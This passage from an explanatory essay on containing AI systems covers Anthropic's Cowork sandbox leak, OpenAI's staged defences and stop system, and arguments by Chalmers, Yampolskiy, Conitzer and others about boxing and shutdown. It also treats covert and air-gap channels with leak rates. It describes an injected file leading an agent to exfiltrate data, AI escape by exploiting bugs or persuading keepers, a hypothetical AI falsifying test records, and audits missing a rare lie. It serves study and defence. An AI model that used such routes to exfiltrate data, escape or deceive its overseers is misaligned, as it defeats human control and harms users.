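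Cowork leaves the user's passwords in the host computer's password store. For each session, it gives the virtual machine a temporary credential with narrower permissions, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own credentials. This protects the passwords as long as Claude stays inside the virtual machine, but a program that broke out onto the host might be able to reach them.

Cowork leaked data even though nothing broke out of the virtual machine. Its network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter let the upload through because it was going to an approved address.

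Anthropic had thought of the approved list as a list of addresses. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address, which in this case included storing files in a stranger's account. The fix was a second filter that passes a request only if it carries the credential issued to that virtual machine. Least privilege therefore has to apply to the functions behind an address as well as to the address. The leak also resembles Lampson's bill, because it used a channel that the operators had opened on purpose.

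Anthropic had built the part that failed itself. The company reports that the standard hypervisors and sandboxing tools held up in all of its products, and that the flaws were in its own additions. Many attackers have tested the standard tools over the years, but few had tested Anthropic's filter. This is one company's experience over about two years, but it is a practical reason to follow economy of mechanism and write as little new security code as possible.

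Isolation also had a drawback that Anthropic hadn't expected. Large companies often install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect intruders. Customers who tried Cowork found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained Claude. Administrators can now collect logs of what happened, but only afterwards, and Anthropic admits that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring. So a stronger barrier can weaken compromise recording, and an engineer who expects the barrier to fail has to consider both. The expected-loss formula doesn't show this directly, but a sandbox that lowers *p* may raise *H*, because an escape that goes unnoticed for a month will probably do more harm than one noticed within an hour.

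### How OpenAI's defences change between research and release

OpenAI also expects individual barriers to fail, but it relies on different defences at different stages of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists four: alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, describes which of these OpenAI depends on most at each stage.

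| Stage | How people use the model | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Use by the public and by organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

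OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have completed its safety training. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. It also monitors them, because it concluded from a breakout in July 2026 that sandboxing alone couldn't contain a highly capable model.

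Once employees start using the model for their own work, it can reach the company's source code and internal systems, which OpenAI itself describes as a major change in risk. Least privilege allows this access, because a program that helps to write a company's software needs access to that software. OpenAI requires tests of the model's behaviour first, and from then on it depends less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring, which set no hard limit. As the blast radius grows, *H* in the formula rises sharply, and OpenAI relies on a low *p* and on noticing trouble early. Anthropic advises containing the agent through its environment first and steering the model's behaviour second, but it too has given Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

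Several of OpenAI's repairs in 2026 closely follow principles that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges, which programs hold even when they don't need them. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle *least common mechanism* and recommended it because anything that several users share may carry information between them. The company is also improving its security logs, which follows the principle of *compromise recording*.

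A system for stopping research jobs, announced in November, follows more of these principles. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks with a central service that the job still has permission. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the model produces no output if the central service fails, so the default is refusal. The check's location reflects economy of mechanism. According to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI put it in the software that runs the models because that software has few, uniform routes through it, while researchers' own programs are scattered and change often.

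The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores permission decisions instead of checking each time. Saltzer and Schroeder had told designers to be sceptical of that shortcut, since a stored permission may be out of date. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program has decided to stop the job, and before that a monitor has to notice something wrong. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's target in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up, and the staff who receive a serious alert may take another 30 minutes to check whether it is false before they are expected to pause the work. An hour may be soon enough to stop an agent that is slowly working through a company's systems, but it is far too long to stop one from sending out a password, which takes less than a second. After that, the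 company can only cancel the password, which limits the harm if nobody has used it yet.

### When the worst remaining outcome is intolerable

Very different dangers can have the same expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $1 million. A large company could survive the first loss, but no company could pay for the second. Limiting damage is therefore enough only if the operators and everyone else affected could tolerate the worst outcome that remains. Sometimes they can't, because the program's job requires access to something whose loss nobody could tolerate. In other cases the danger comes from the program's own abilities, such as breaking into other people's computers, which remain after its passwords are taken away.

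People who favour limiting damage reply that operators can also consider the blast radius when deciding whether to use a program at all. Operators first rule out any arrangement whose worst outcome they couldn't accept, however unlikely, and compare expected losses only among the rest. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it decided that the blast radius of a model called Claude Mythos Preview was too large for release. It still expected to release models of similar ability more broadly once its safeguards had matured and defenders had strengthened critical systems. The blast radius can therefore shrink without any change to the model, because it depends partly on how well other people protect themselves. Anthropic accepts that some risk will always remain.

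If a program's worst outcome is intolerable, even a small chance that a containment proof rests on a wrong assumption may be too much. Refusing to run the program avoids that risk but gives up everything useful it could have done. A supporter of airtight containment could rightly object that this rules out programs that a proven boundary might have made usable.

The reply works less well before release. A company that withholds a model from customers still has it on its own computers, where staff may continue to train and test it. OpenAI's breakout in July happened at that stage. A developer who finds the blast radius there intolerable can stop the work or isolate it much more strictly, but isolating it that strictly comes close to requiring airtight containment.

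Limiting damage also requires operators to know how much damage the software could do. In the Cowork leak, Anthropic believed it had allowed traffic to one trusted address, but it had actually allowed uploads to any account there. Removing privileges limits the damage only if the engineers understand what the remaining privileges permit, and a more capable program may find uses for them that the engineers haven't.

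## The case that no isolation is enough for a sufficiently capable program

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that neither a proven boundary nor a limit on privileges would be enough to contain a program far more capable than its keepers. Such a program might find a flaw that no engineer had thought of, or get a person to let it out. They conclude that isolation can't be the main safeguard, though several would still use it as an extra one. Most have in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that would outdo the best human minds in practically every field.

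### The leakproof singularity

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what it would take to isolate such a system perfectly. He used "singularity" to mean a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. He suggested letting this happen inside a simulated world whose laws allow nothing to get out, so that people could study the systems before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. He called this ideal a leakproof singularity.

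He then argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless. A system is useful to its makers only if it affects them, and they must at least observe it. Observation carries information out of the simulated world, so a world that people can learn from isn't sealed. The law firm had the same problem with its translator's letter.

Chalmers's next step is more contentious. People control the exit, so a system that can work out what would persuade them can get out. It might offer to cure diseases, or point out how many people will die while its keepers hesitate. Even without talking to them, it might be able to learn enough psychology from human texts to behave in ways that would lead anyone watching to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well as out. But even a simulated world without books contains clues about its designers, because they chose its laws.

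Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. His point about observation is sound, but it shows only that some information gets out. A person can read a thermometer without coming under its control. Whether a superintelligence could control its observers depends on how much it can communicate and how easily they give in, and Chalmers had no measurements of either.

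Chalmers was more hopeful about systems that are not yet far beyond human ability. He expected at least an initial period of fairly safe observation if people avoided communicating with them, so he still recommended building AI in virtual worlds. In a later reply to his critics, he imagined superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and collect only statistics at the end. He thought such simulations might pose little danger, because the greatest risk of leakage comes from those that somebody observes.

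### What the container would have to do

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2012) treated Chalmers's ideal as a computer security problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the system.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) starts from the needs of testers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most mental tasks. Developers would want to test such a system before trusting it, but they can't test it without running it, and running a capable enough system may already be dangerous.

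A system needn't be hostile to break out of its isolation. One example is an AGI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. The AGI might use such a bug to raise its score, then find another in the software that runs the game, and end up running its own code on a server. Its training would have rewarded it for breaking out at each stage.

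Even if the server were disconnected from the internet, the program could still falsify the test records, disable the monitoring or leave something behind in the hardware. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container that also protects the records, lets testers repeat a run exactly, restores the hardware afterwards and stops simultaneous tests from communicating. No software available in 2016 met all their requirements.

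In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers divided the work into seven subproblems.

| Subproblem | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Nobody knows what a future system will aim for or be able to do. |
| Security against usability | Developers may break a safeguard that gets in the way of their work. |
| Concrete mechanisms | Engineers designed the existing tools for other threats, and rarely for programs spread over many machines. |
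| Sensitive information | Psychology books or hardware manuals could help a program to plan an escape. |
| Human factors | The program may persuade its keepers, or trick an untrained person into plugging something in. |
| Tripwires, which shut the program down if it behaves suspiciously | The program must not be able to study or remove them, and staff may ignore them after false alarms. |
| Graceful degradation | The container must still hold when one of its parts turns out to have a flaw. |

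A proof about a kernel helps mainly with the mechanisms. The developers can't use it to predict what the system will aim for, and it can't stop staff from ignoring an alarm.

Babcock and colleagues also found that every major virtual machine and sandbox product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand a smarter-than-human program. This is fair evidence about large, unverified products but much weaker evidence about a small, formally verified kernel. Even such a kernel depends on its hardware. Their 2016 paper mentions a hardware fault that let a script corrupt a computer's memory, which the script's programming language should have prevented.

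They agreed that containment is not a long-term solution. They hoped that developers would eventually build a system that learns and promotes what people value and helps its makers find and fix its faults. Such a system wouldn't need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get it right the first time, and they can't find their mistakes without running it somewhere. So even someone who expects isolation to fail against a superintelligence has a reason to use it on earlier systems.

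### Games with a gatekeeper

Chalmers cited role-playing games as evidence that an AI could talk its way out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI, communicating by text with another person who played a gatekeeper with the power to release it. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for an agreed minimum time, and the AI won only if the gatekeeper chose to let it go. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports five games. He won the first two, for $10 and $20. After people began offering him thousands of dollars, he played three more, winning one and losing two.

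Both players had to keep the conversation secret because Yudkowsky didn't want people to read how he had won and insist that they would have answered differently. The secrecy is understandable in a bet, but it prevents researchers from telling whether he found an argument that would work on a trained guard or wore down somebody who knew there was no AI and had only $10 at stake. Five games are also very few. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of the public, three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

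One honest win by the AI in these games is enough to show that a person's certainty that nothing could persuade them is poor security. The games show much less about an organisation. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a later game in which the AI lost to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, ruling out some tests as illegal and going away to consult other people. Real keepers could also think about a request overnight and ask their colleagues, which the game doesn't allow.

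Yet the same gatekeeper gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to live video from people's phones. The access was imaginary, but it suggests that escape isn't the only danger, because a system has less need to escape if its keepers give it what it asks for.

### A proof that no test can clear every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that containment is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. The strategy needs a harm-checker that always finishes and correctly determines, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm anyone.

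Their proof builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If there were such a program, somebody could write another that asks it for a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. The proof that there is no perfect harm-checker has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world.
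2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program does harm. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists, and give it the new program. It will answer "harmful" if T stops and "harmless" if T doesn't.
5. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm-checker exists.

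For example, suppose T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Suppose the harmful part deletes a hospital's records. Given unlimited time and memory, the program will delete the records if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. A checker that correctly declared this program safe would have settled the conjecture.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including programs like this one, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

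The five steps are valid, but they concern prediction, and a boundary can work without it. The law firm's translator can't send a file over a network if its computer isn't connected to one, whatever the program would otherwise do. The proof itself relies on such a boundary, because its first step assumes that an isolated machine harms nobody. This assumption concerns an ideal machine, so it doesn't show that real isolation works, but a proof that starts from it can't show that isolation fails.

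The definition of "containable" is also very demanding, because the control strategy has to allow every harmless run. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that simulates a program for a million steps, approves it if it has stopped by then without doing harm, and refuses it otherwise. If the simulation is accurate, this checker always finishes and never approves a harmful run, but it refuses every harmless run that needs more than a million steps.

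The theorem also does not mean that any particular program is impossible to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues compare their problem to finding "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. No general method can recognise a busy beaver, but by 2016 mathematicians had identified the busy beavers for every size up to four internal states.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't work under such restrictions. This may be true, but computability theory can't establish it, because it is a claim about usefulness. Engineers can also restrict what a program's actions can do instead of restricting the program itself. In Moon and Varshney's agent framework, the language model may choose any available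 action, and a proof establishes limits on what those actions can do.

Still, no general test can certify every safe program and reject every unsafe one. This matters most when a contained system writes software for use outside. Any test its keepers apply to that software will sometimes reject a safe program, approve a dangerous one or fail to give an answer. A careful keeper will choose to reject some safe programs, but the theorem doesn't determine how many.

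Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that people use their phones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They call this confidence "practical safety" and doubt that it would carry over to a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

### Influence through the reader

Limiting what a program can write can reduce its influence on the people who read its output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses a confined AI that only answers questions. If it could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", it would need much longer to manipulate anyone. Each answer would carry at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, so a hundred answers would carry fewer than 160 bits, about as much as twenty typed characters.

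A yes-or-no answer is too short for a persuasive speech, but it can do harm if people act on it. A false "yes" when asked whether a new drug is safe could kill thousands. Schroeder de Witt similarly argued that a single leaked bit may be the one that matters. The Oxford paper also warns that an AI could use its answers to push human development in a direction it chooses.

A narrow answer is much safer if people can check it without trusting the program. They can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together. They can give a mathematical proof to an automatic proof checker without reading it, and learn only that the theorem is true. But many of the questions for which people would want a superintelligence, such as how to end poverty, have answers that nobody can check quickly.

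Babcock and colleagues thought that limiting an AGI to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would also make it much less useful and much harder to develop. In their 2017 guidelines, they predicted that competing developers would reject measures with these drawbacks for fear of falling behind.

The Oxford paper suggests checking a random sample of the AI's answers when people could work them out themselves, given enough time. The keepers choose the sample only after the AI has answered, so it can't know which answers they will check. According to the paper, a thousand checked answers would give a pretty good estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, however many questions it had answered. This is true of its average accuracy. If all thousand are correct, the error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But if an AI answered 100,000 questions and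 lied once, when it mattered most, the check would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the lie.

The Oxford paper still favours boxing, because a good physical box would leave the AI with no way out except through people. Turchin (2021) likewise calls confinement a low-quality solution, but one that could stop some treacherous AIs if developers used it as an additional measure.

### A sandbox designed to be broken

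*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a design in which isolation serves partly as an alarm. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and it runs inside two nested sandboxes. The outer sandbox is as strong as its designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a button that switches the AI off. If the AI can't reach the button, it pursues its second goal of doing useful work. An AI with a dangerous ability should be able to use that ability to escape the inner sandbox and press the button.

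For example, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the web, directly or by persuading a person to help, visiting that page would be the quickest way to achieve its goal of being shut down.

Conitzer doesn't rely on the outer sandbox alone, because the AI needs some way to communicate with people. Even if it can send only text messages, it may persuade somebody to change the computers around it. He considers sealing the sandbox completely while the AI runs and reading its work only after shutting it down, but notes that the AI could still write something that tricks readers into restarting it outside the sandbox. An AI that cared only about what happened before its shutdown would seem to have no reason to try this, but it might suspect that somebody was reading its work early.

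Delayed reading would still remove some of the advantages that Yudkowsky had in his games. The AI couldn't adjust its arguments to the readers' replies, and the readers could spend a month on the text and consult anyone they liked. But they couldn't ask follow-up questions while the AI was running.

Conitzer also lists the assumptions he would need to prove that the shutdown scheme works. The designers must have anticipated every dangerous ability and made sure that a weaker AI could already break the inner sandbox. Developers must test such an AI before they build a dangerous one, which they can't do if abilities increase in large jumps. The AI must choose to press the button as soon as it can. After it does, people must stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and worries that developers would instead keep strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI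 went back to work.

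## Can every channel out be closed?

Defenders of airtight containment want every channel out of a system closed, including unintended ones, while engineers who prefer to limit damage will tolerate a leak if it is slow enough. Part of this disagreement is empirical, and researchers have measured how fast many of these channels leak data and what it takes to close them.

### Why sharing creates a channel

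When two programs share a limited resource, such as a processor, memory, a disk or a network link, each can detect the other's activity from how much is left. Similarly, in a house with weak water pressure, someone in the shower can tell when someone else turns on a tap, and if they had agreed on a code, they could send messages this way. In 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents it had isolated could still signal to one another.

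*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of a 1985 American security standard, distinguishes two types of covert channel. In a storage channel, one program changes something that the system stores, and another program reads it, directly or indirectly. The shared counter in the toy system and Lampson's file locks are examples. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the machine, and another detects the resulting change in its own speed.

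Storage channels are easier to deal with, and seL4's proof already covers those inside its kernel. Timing is harder because a processor's official description, its instruction set, specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. This leaves manufacturers free to make processors faster, partly by adding caches of recently used data. But when a program's speed depends on what ran recently, the program can use that speed to detect what ran, as Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*.

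An innocent program can leak a secret just by running normally, through what engineers call a side channel. Containment has to deal with hostile programs, which can leak much faster because their authors can choose the signal that the receiver will notice most easily.

### How much gets through the noise

Other programs also affect the load on a shared machine, so the receiver will often misread the signal. Lampson saw that the right encoding can still get a message through reliably, though more slowly, as long as the leaking program has any effect on the machine, however small.

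Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 gives the rate. Suppose the sender transmits ones and zeros, and the receiver misreads each one with probability *e*, independently of the others. The capacity *C* is the most information that each signal can reliably carry, on average:

*C* = 1 − *H*(*e*), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

*H* is the entropy of the error rate, which measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given signal is wrong. If the receiver misreads 11 per cent of the signals, *H* is 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.5, so each signal carries about half a bit.

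At an error rate of 50 per cent the capacity is zero, because the received signal is no more informative than a coin toss. At 49 per cent it is about 0.0003 bits per signal. A crude method is to send the same bit 40,000 times and let the receiver take the majority, which will be wrong about three times in 100,000. The best codes need only about 3,500 signals per bit. With such a code, a program that could send a thousand signals a second would get a 128-bit encryption key out in less than eight minutes.

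### The American standard of 1985

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) set out security requirements for computers and how to evaluate them. Suppliers of computers that held information at several levels of classification had to look for covert channels. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) collected good practice for finding and handling these channels.

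Even for such systems, the drafters of the criteria didn't demand that suppliers close every channel. They thought that many slow channels were so deeply built into the design that removing them could be very expensive. Narrowing a channel also often slows the machine for its legitimate users. They therefore judged channels by their speed:

- Above 100 bits a second, a channel counts as "high" bandwidth, and a system for classified information should not contain one.
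- Below 1 bit a second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

A channel of half a bit a second was therefore usually acceptable, but still fast enough to need auditing. The drafters also recognised that removing every channel of 1 bit a second or more would make some systems too slow to use, so they relied on auditing there as well.

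The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, published in 1985, classes a covert channel as high-bandwidth if it can carry more than 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally displayed it. A home internet connection of 100 million bits a second is a million times faster than those terminals, so the same reasoning would now permit far faster leaks, even though leaking a key does as much harm as it did in 1985.

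### Small secrets and large ones

The protection a speed limit gives depends on the size of the secret. A terabyte, a plausible size for the weights of a large AI model, is 8 trillion bits.

| Speed of the channel | Time to leak a 128-bit key | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 21 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 2 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits a second | 1.3 seconds | 2,500 years |

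A limit of 1 bit a second on the channel makes stealing the weights through it hopeless but hardly delays the theft of a key. The limit protects the weights only if the thief can't get them another way. For example, a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights can decrypt it with the stolen key.

The limit also has to cover all the channels combined and the program's entire run. A thousand programs leaking 1 bit a second each could divide the terabyte among themselves and send it out in 250 years. One program leaking at that speed for a year could send out almost 4 megabytes, or about four million characters of plain text. Auditing helps if the operators can make a leaked secret worthless, for instance by replacing the key, but they can audit only the channels they know about.

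For people who favour limiting damage, the calculation suggests narrowing the channels to protect large secrets and keeping small secrets out of the program's reach. Keeping secrets out of reach works for passwords and keys that the program doesn't need, but not when its job involves the small secret, such as the medical diagnosis in Schroeder de Witt's argument. Slowing the channels without closing them won't protect a single bit for long either.

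### The processor flaws of 2018

For years most engineers considered covert channels a minor threat, because they need a program on the inside that cooperates with the thief. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that undermined this view. To save time, many processors guess what a program will do next and start on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the caches that can reveal data the operating system was supposed to protect. An attacker using Spectre could make non-malicious code leak data through these traces, without a cooperating program.

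Manufacturers and software companies issued patches, but researchers have continued to find leaks of this general kind. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes automated tests of whether processors keep programs, kernels and virtual machines apart. The 304 test campaigns, which took 88 machine-days, detected all six known leaks that were possible in the configurations tested, reproduced six known flaws in patches, and found four new leaks. One new leak exposed information about data in one virtual machine to another. Intel had already documented a second in its processors, but AMD had claimed in a white paper that its own weren't vulnerable.

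The tests are good evidence that this method works, because it found every known leak it could have found. They are also evidence against relying on a manufacturer's assurance, or on a virtual machine's record of keeping programs apart, when the program inside may be looking for a timing channel.

### Time protection

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argued that operating systems should keep programs from affecting one another's speed, just as they keep them out of one another's memory. They built this into an experimental version of seL4, whose existing proof does not cover timing.

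The design combines several measures. When programs take turns on a processor core, the kernel clears the core's caches at each switch. Clearing takes longer if the last program left more behind, so the kernel waits for a fixed time before it starts the next one. The larger caches outside the core would take too long to clear, so the kernel divides them and gives each program a part. Each program also gets its own copy of nearly all of the kernel, because a shared kernel can carry signals too.

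The researchers tested the design by writing pairs of programs that tried to communicate. When only the programs' own memory was kept apart, one pair could signal through the shared kernel at 395 bits a second, almost four times the 1985 threshold for "high" bandwidth. Time protection, when fully applied, cut this to a level that Ge and colleagues call closed or negligible. The table shows this result and three others, in thousandths of a bit per signal.

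| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Highest value consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel, Intel processor | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Innermost data cache, Intel processor | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache, Intel processor | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Time taken by switches, Arm processor | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

The last column shows how large a leak could seem to be present by chance. The researchers calculated this after shuffling their measurements to destroy any connection with the signals. A result no higher than this is consistent with there being no leak, though Ge and colleagues point out that no sample of measurements could prove there is none.

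Two of the results are above that level. Ge and colleagues attribute the larger one to a part of the Intel processor that fetches data before a program needs it. When they switched this part off, the leak fell to 6.4, still above the limit of 4.1. The remaining leak through the kernel is only 0.6 thousandths of a bit per signal, but if it is real, 500 signals a second would leak about 0.3 bits a second, enough to reveal a key in about seven minutes. Whether the leak is "negligible" therefore depends on the size of the secret, as it does for the 1985 thresholds.

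The protection had little effect on speed. On the Intel machine, dividing the caches slowed most of the test programs by less than 2 per cent. The researchers also tested two programs under full protection, giving each half the cache and running a hostile program on the same machine. These two slowed by 0.1 and 5.5 per cent. On the Arm machine, one program slowed by 0.3 per cent and another ran 2 per cent faster, because the hostile program could no longer push its data out of the cache.

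These figures apply only if the machine runs no one else's programs at the same time as the hostile one, even on another core. Many operators would find that expensive. Programs on different cores share the connection to memory, and Ge and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to close that channel on the hardware of the time. Cloud companies make their money by running many customers' programs at once, so for cloud computers the researchers aimed only to stop side channels.

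### Better hardware and an unfinished proof

Better hardware can remove some of these leftovers. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) describes a new instruction that clears all traces of past programs from a simple processor core, except the data they explicitly stored. The instruction closed every channel the researchers tested, with any remaining leakage well below the accuracy of their measurements. It took about 320 processor cycles per switch between programs. A simpler version that only marked the cached data as invalid didn't work.

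Fast modern processors are much more complicated and have far more hidden memory to clear. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the method to a commercial RISC-V core of this kind. They had to add only one instruction, because the core already had most of the others they needed. Measured leakage through the three channels they reported on fell to a level consistent with no leak, and the test programs slowed by 1.0 per cent on average and by less than 1.6 per cent at worst.

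Measurements can't rule out a channel that nobody tested, so Buckley and colleagues have worked on a proof. A complete record of what a kernel does to the caches would depend on details that manufacturers keep private, so the proof instead uses a list of every memory address the kernel might touch on a program's behalf. If every address on the list is within that program's share of memory, and the hardware clears and divides its caches as specified, then no information passes through hardware timing. The result covers only a single core and programs that aren't allowed to communicate.

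In September 2026, Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the team was still working to show that seL4 itself meets the condition about addresses. The team had changed its approach because the original plan left about 685 failures in seL4's existing proofs, even after it had repaired others.

The problem is harder when programs are allowed to communicate. Suppose one program may send data to another, but nothing may flow back. If they share a piece of memory, the receiver changes the cache by reading from it, and the sender can detect the change. Copying the data between separate memories closes this channel, but Sison puts the overhead at roughly 19 to 34 per cent for each page, or block, of memory. The team is now working with hardware that can clear selected parts of the shared cache instead.

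### Across an air gap

Even an air-gapped computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and researchers have shown that a hostile program can vary each of them to send data. *xLED* (2017) and *LED-it-GO* (2017) collect published results, and the times in the last column follow from the speeds.

| What carries the signal | Highest speed | Approximate range | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
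| Heat | 8 bits an hour | 40 centimetres | 16 hours |
| Fan noise | 0.25 bits a second | 15 metres | 9 minutes |
| Hard-disk noise | 3 bits a second | 15 metres | 43 seconds |
| Hard-disk indicator light | 4,000 bits a second | Line of sight | 0.03 seconds |
| Radio waves from a USB connection | 4,800 bits a second | 5 to 10 metres | 0.03 seconds |

*RAMBO* (2024) reported sending hundreds of bits a second by radio from a computer's memory to a nearby receiver. Even the fastest channel in the table would take more than fifty years to send a terabyte. An air gap therefore protects model weights very well, but on its own it doesn't protect something as small as a key.

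The researchers chose conditions that suited the sender, and each of these channels needs a receiver within range. Operators can therefore block most of them with distance and walls, and by keeping phones, cameras and other computers out of the room. An ordinary computer can be a receiver, though. In the heat experiment, two computers standing next to each other exchanged messages in both directions using their built-in temperature sensors. An operator who puts two air-gapped machines side by side, each running a copy of the same untrusted program, hasn't completely isolated the copies.

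### What the remedies cost

**Separate hardware** is the simplest remedy for leaks through a shared processor. For one important program, another computer costs little compared with years of work on a proof. Separate hardware is much more expensive for a company that runs thousands of short jobs for different customers, because many of the machines will often stand idle. If the separate computer has a network connection, the program can still send a message by varying when it uses the network.

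**Fixed schedules** can close a timing channel completely if the hardware allows it. The system acts only at times set in advance, regardless of what the program does, as when seL4 waits before each switch. An operator could also send a network message of the same length every second, filling it with meaningless data if the program has nothing to report. This wastes capacity, because a link that normally carries ten messages a second but sometimes needs to carry a hundred must either send a hundred all the time or delay some messages when traffic is heavy.

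Adding noise to an existing system is easier because it requires no new processor. Lampson suggested slowing the program down or making the machine read from the disk unnecessarily. Near an error rate of 50 per cent, making the signal ten times fainter cuts the channel's capacity a hundredfold. If the receiver misreads 49.9 per cent of the signals instead of 49 per cent, the key that took less than eight minutes to leak takes about twelve hours. But the extra work slows everybody down, and the capacity never reaches zero while the program still has some effect, so noise is best for protecting large secrets.

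Operators might also think of taking away the receiver's clock. Ge and colleagues consider this infeasible except in extremely constrained settings.

### A stated limit on timing

The remaining dispute about shared processors largely concerns hardware that buyers can't inspect. Sison (2026) writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that an operating system needs hardware that lets it divide each shared component between programs or clear it completely, and wait reliably until a fixed time. The Intel and Arm processors that Ge examined lacked some of these features, so the kernel couldn't close every channel on them, but a RISC-V research platform now has them all.

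*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) shows that a manufacturer could also state exactly what a processor's timing reveals. Its specification lists everything that may affect timing. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of the numbers is zero, but its timing may not otherwise depend on the numbers. The paper gives a machine-checked proof that the design of a small processor, which does work ahead of time, reveals nothing beyond what the specification allows through its cycle-by-cycle timing. The proof rules out unknown timing channels as well as known ones, but it doesn't cover power use or physical access to the machine.

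Lau and colleagues' guarantee protects a careful program that keeps its secrets away from everything on the list, but a hostile program could deliberately signal through something on the list, such as the memory addresses it uses. To contain a hostile program, the operating system has to hide the effects whether or not the program cooperates, as time protection does.

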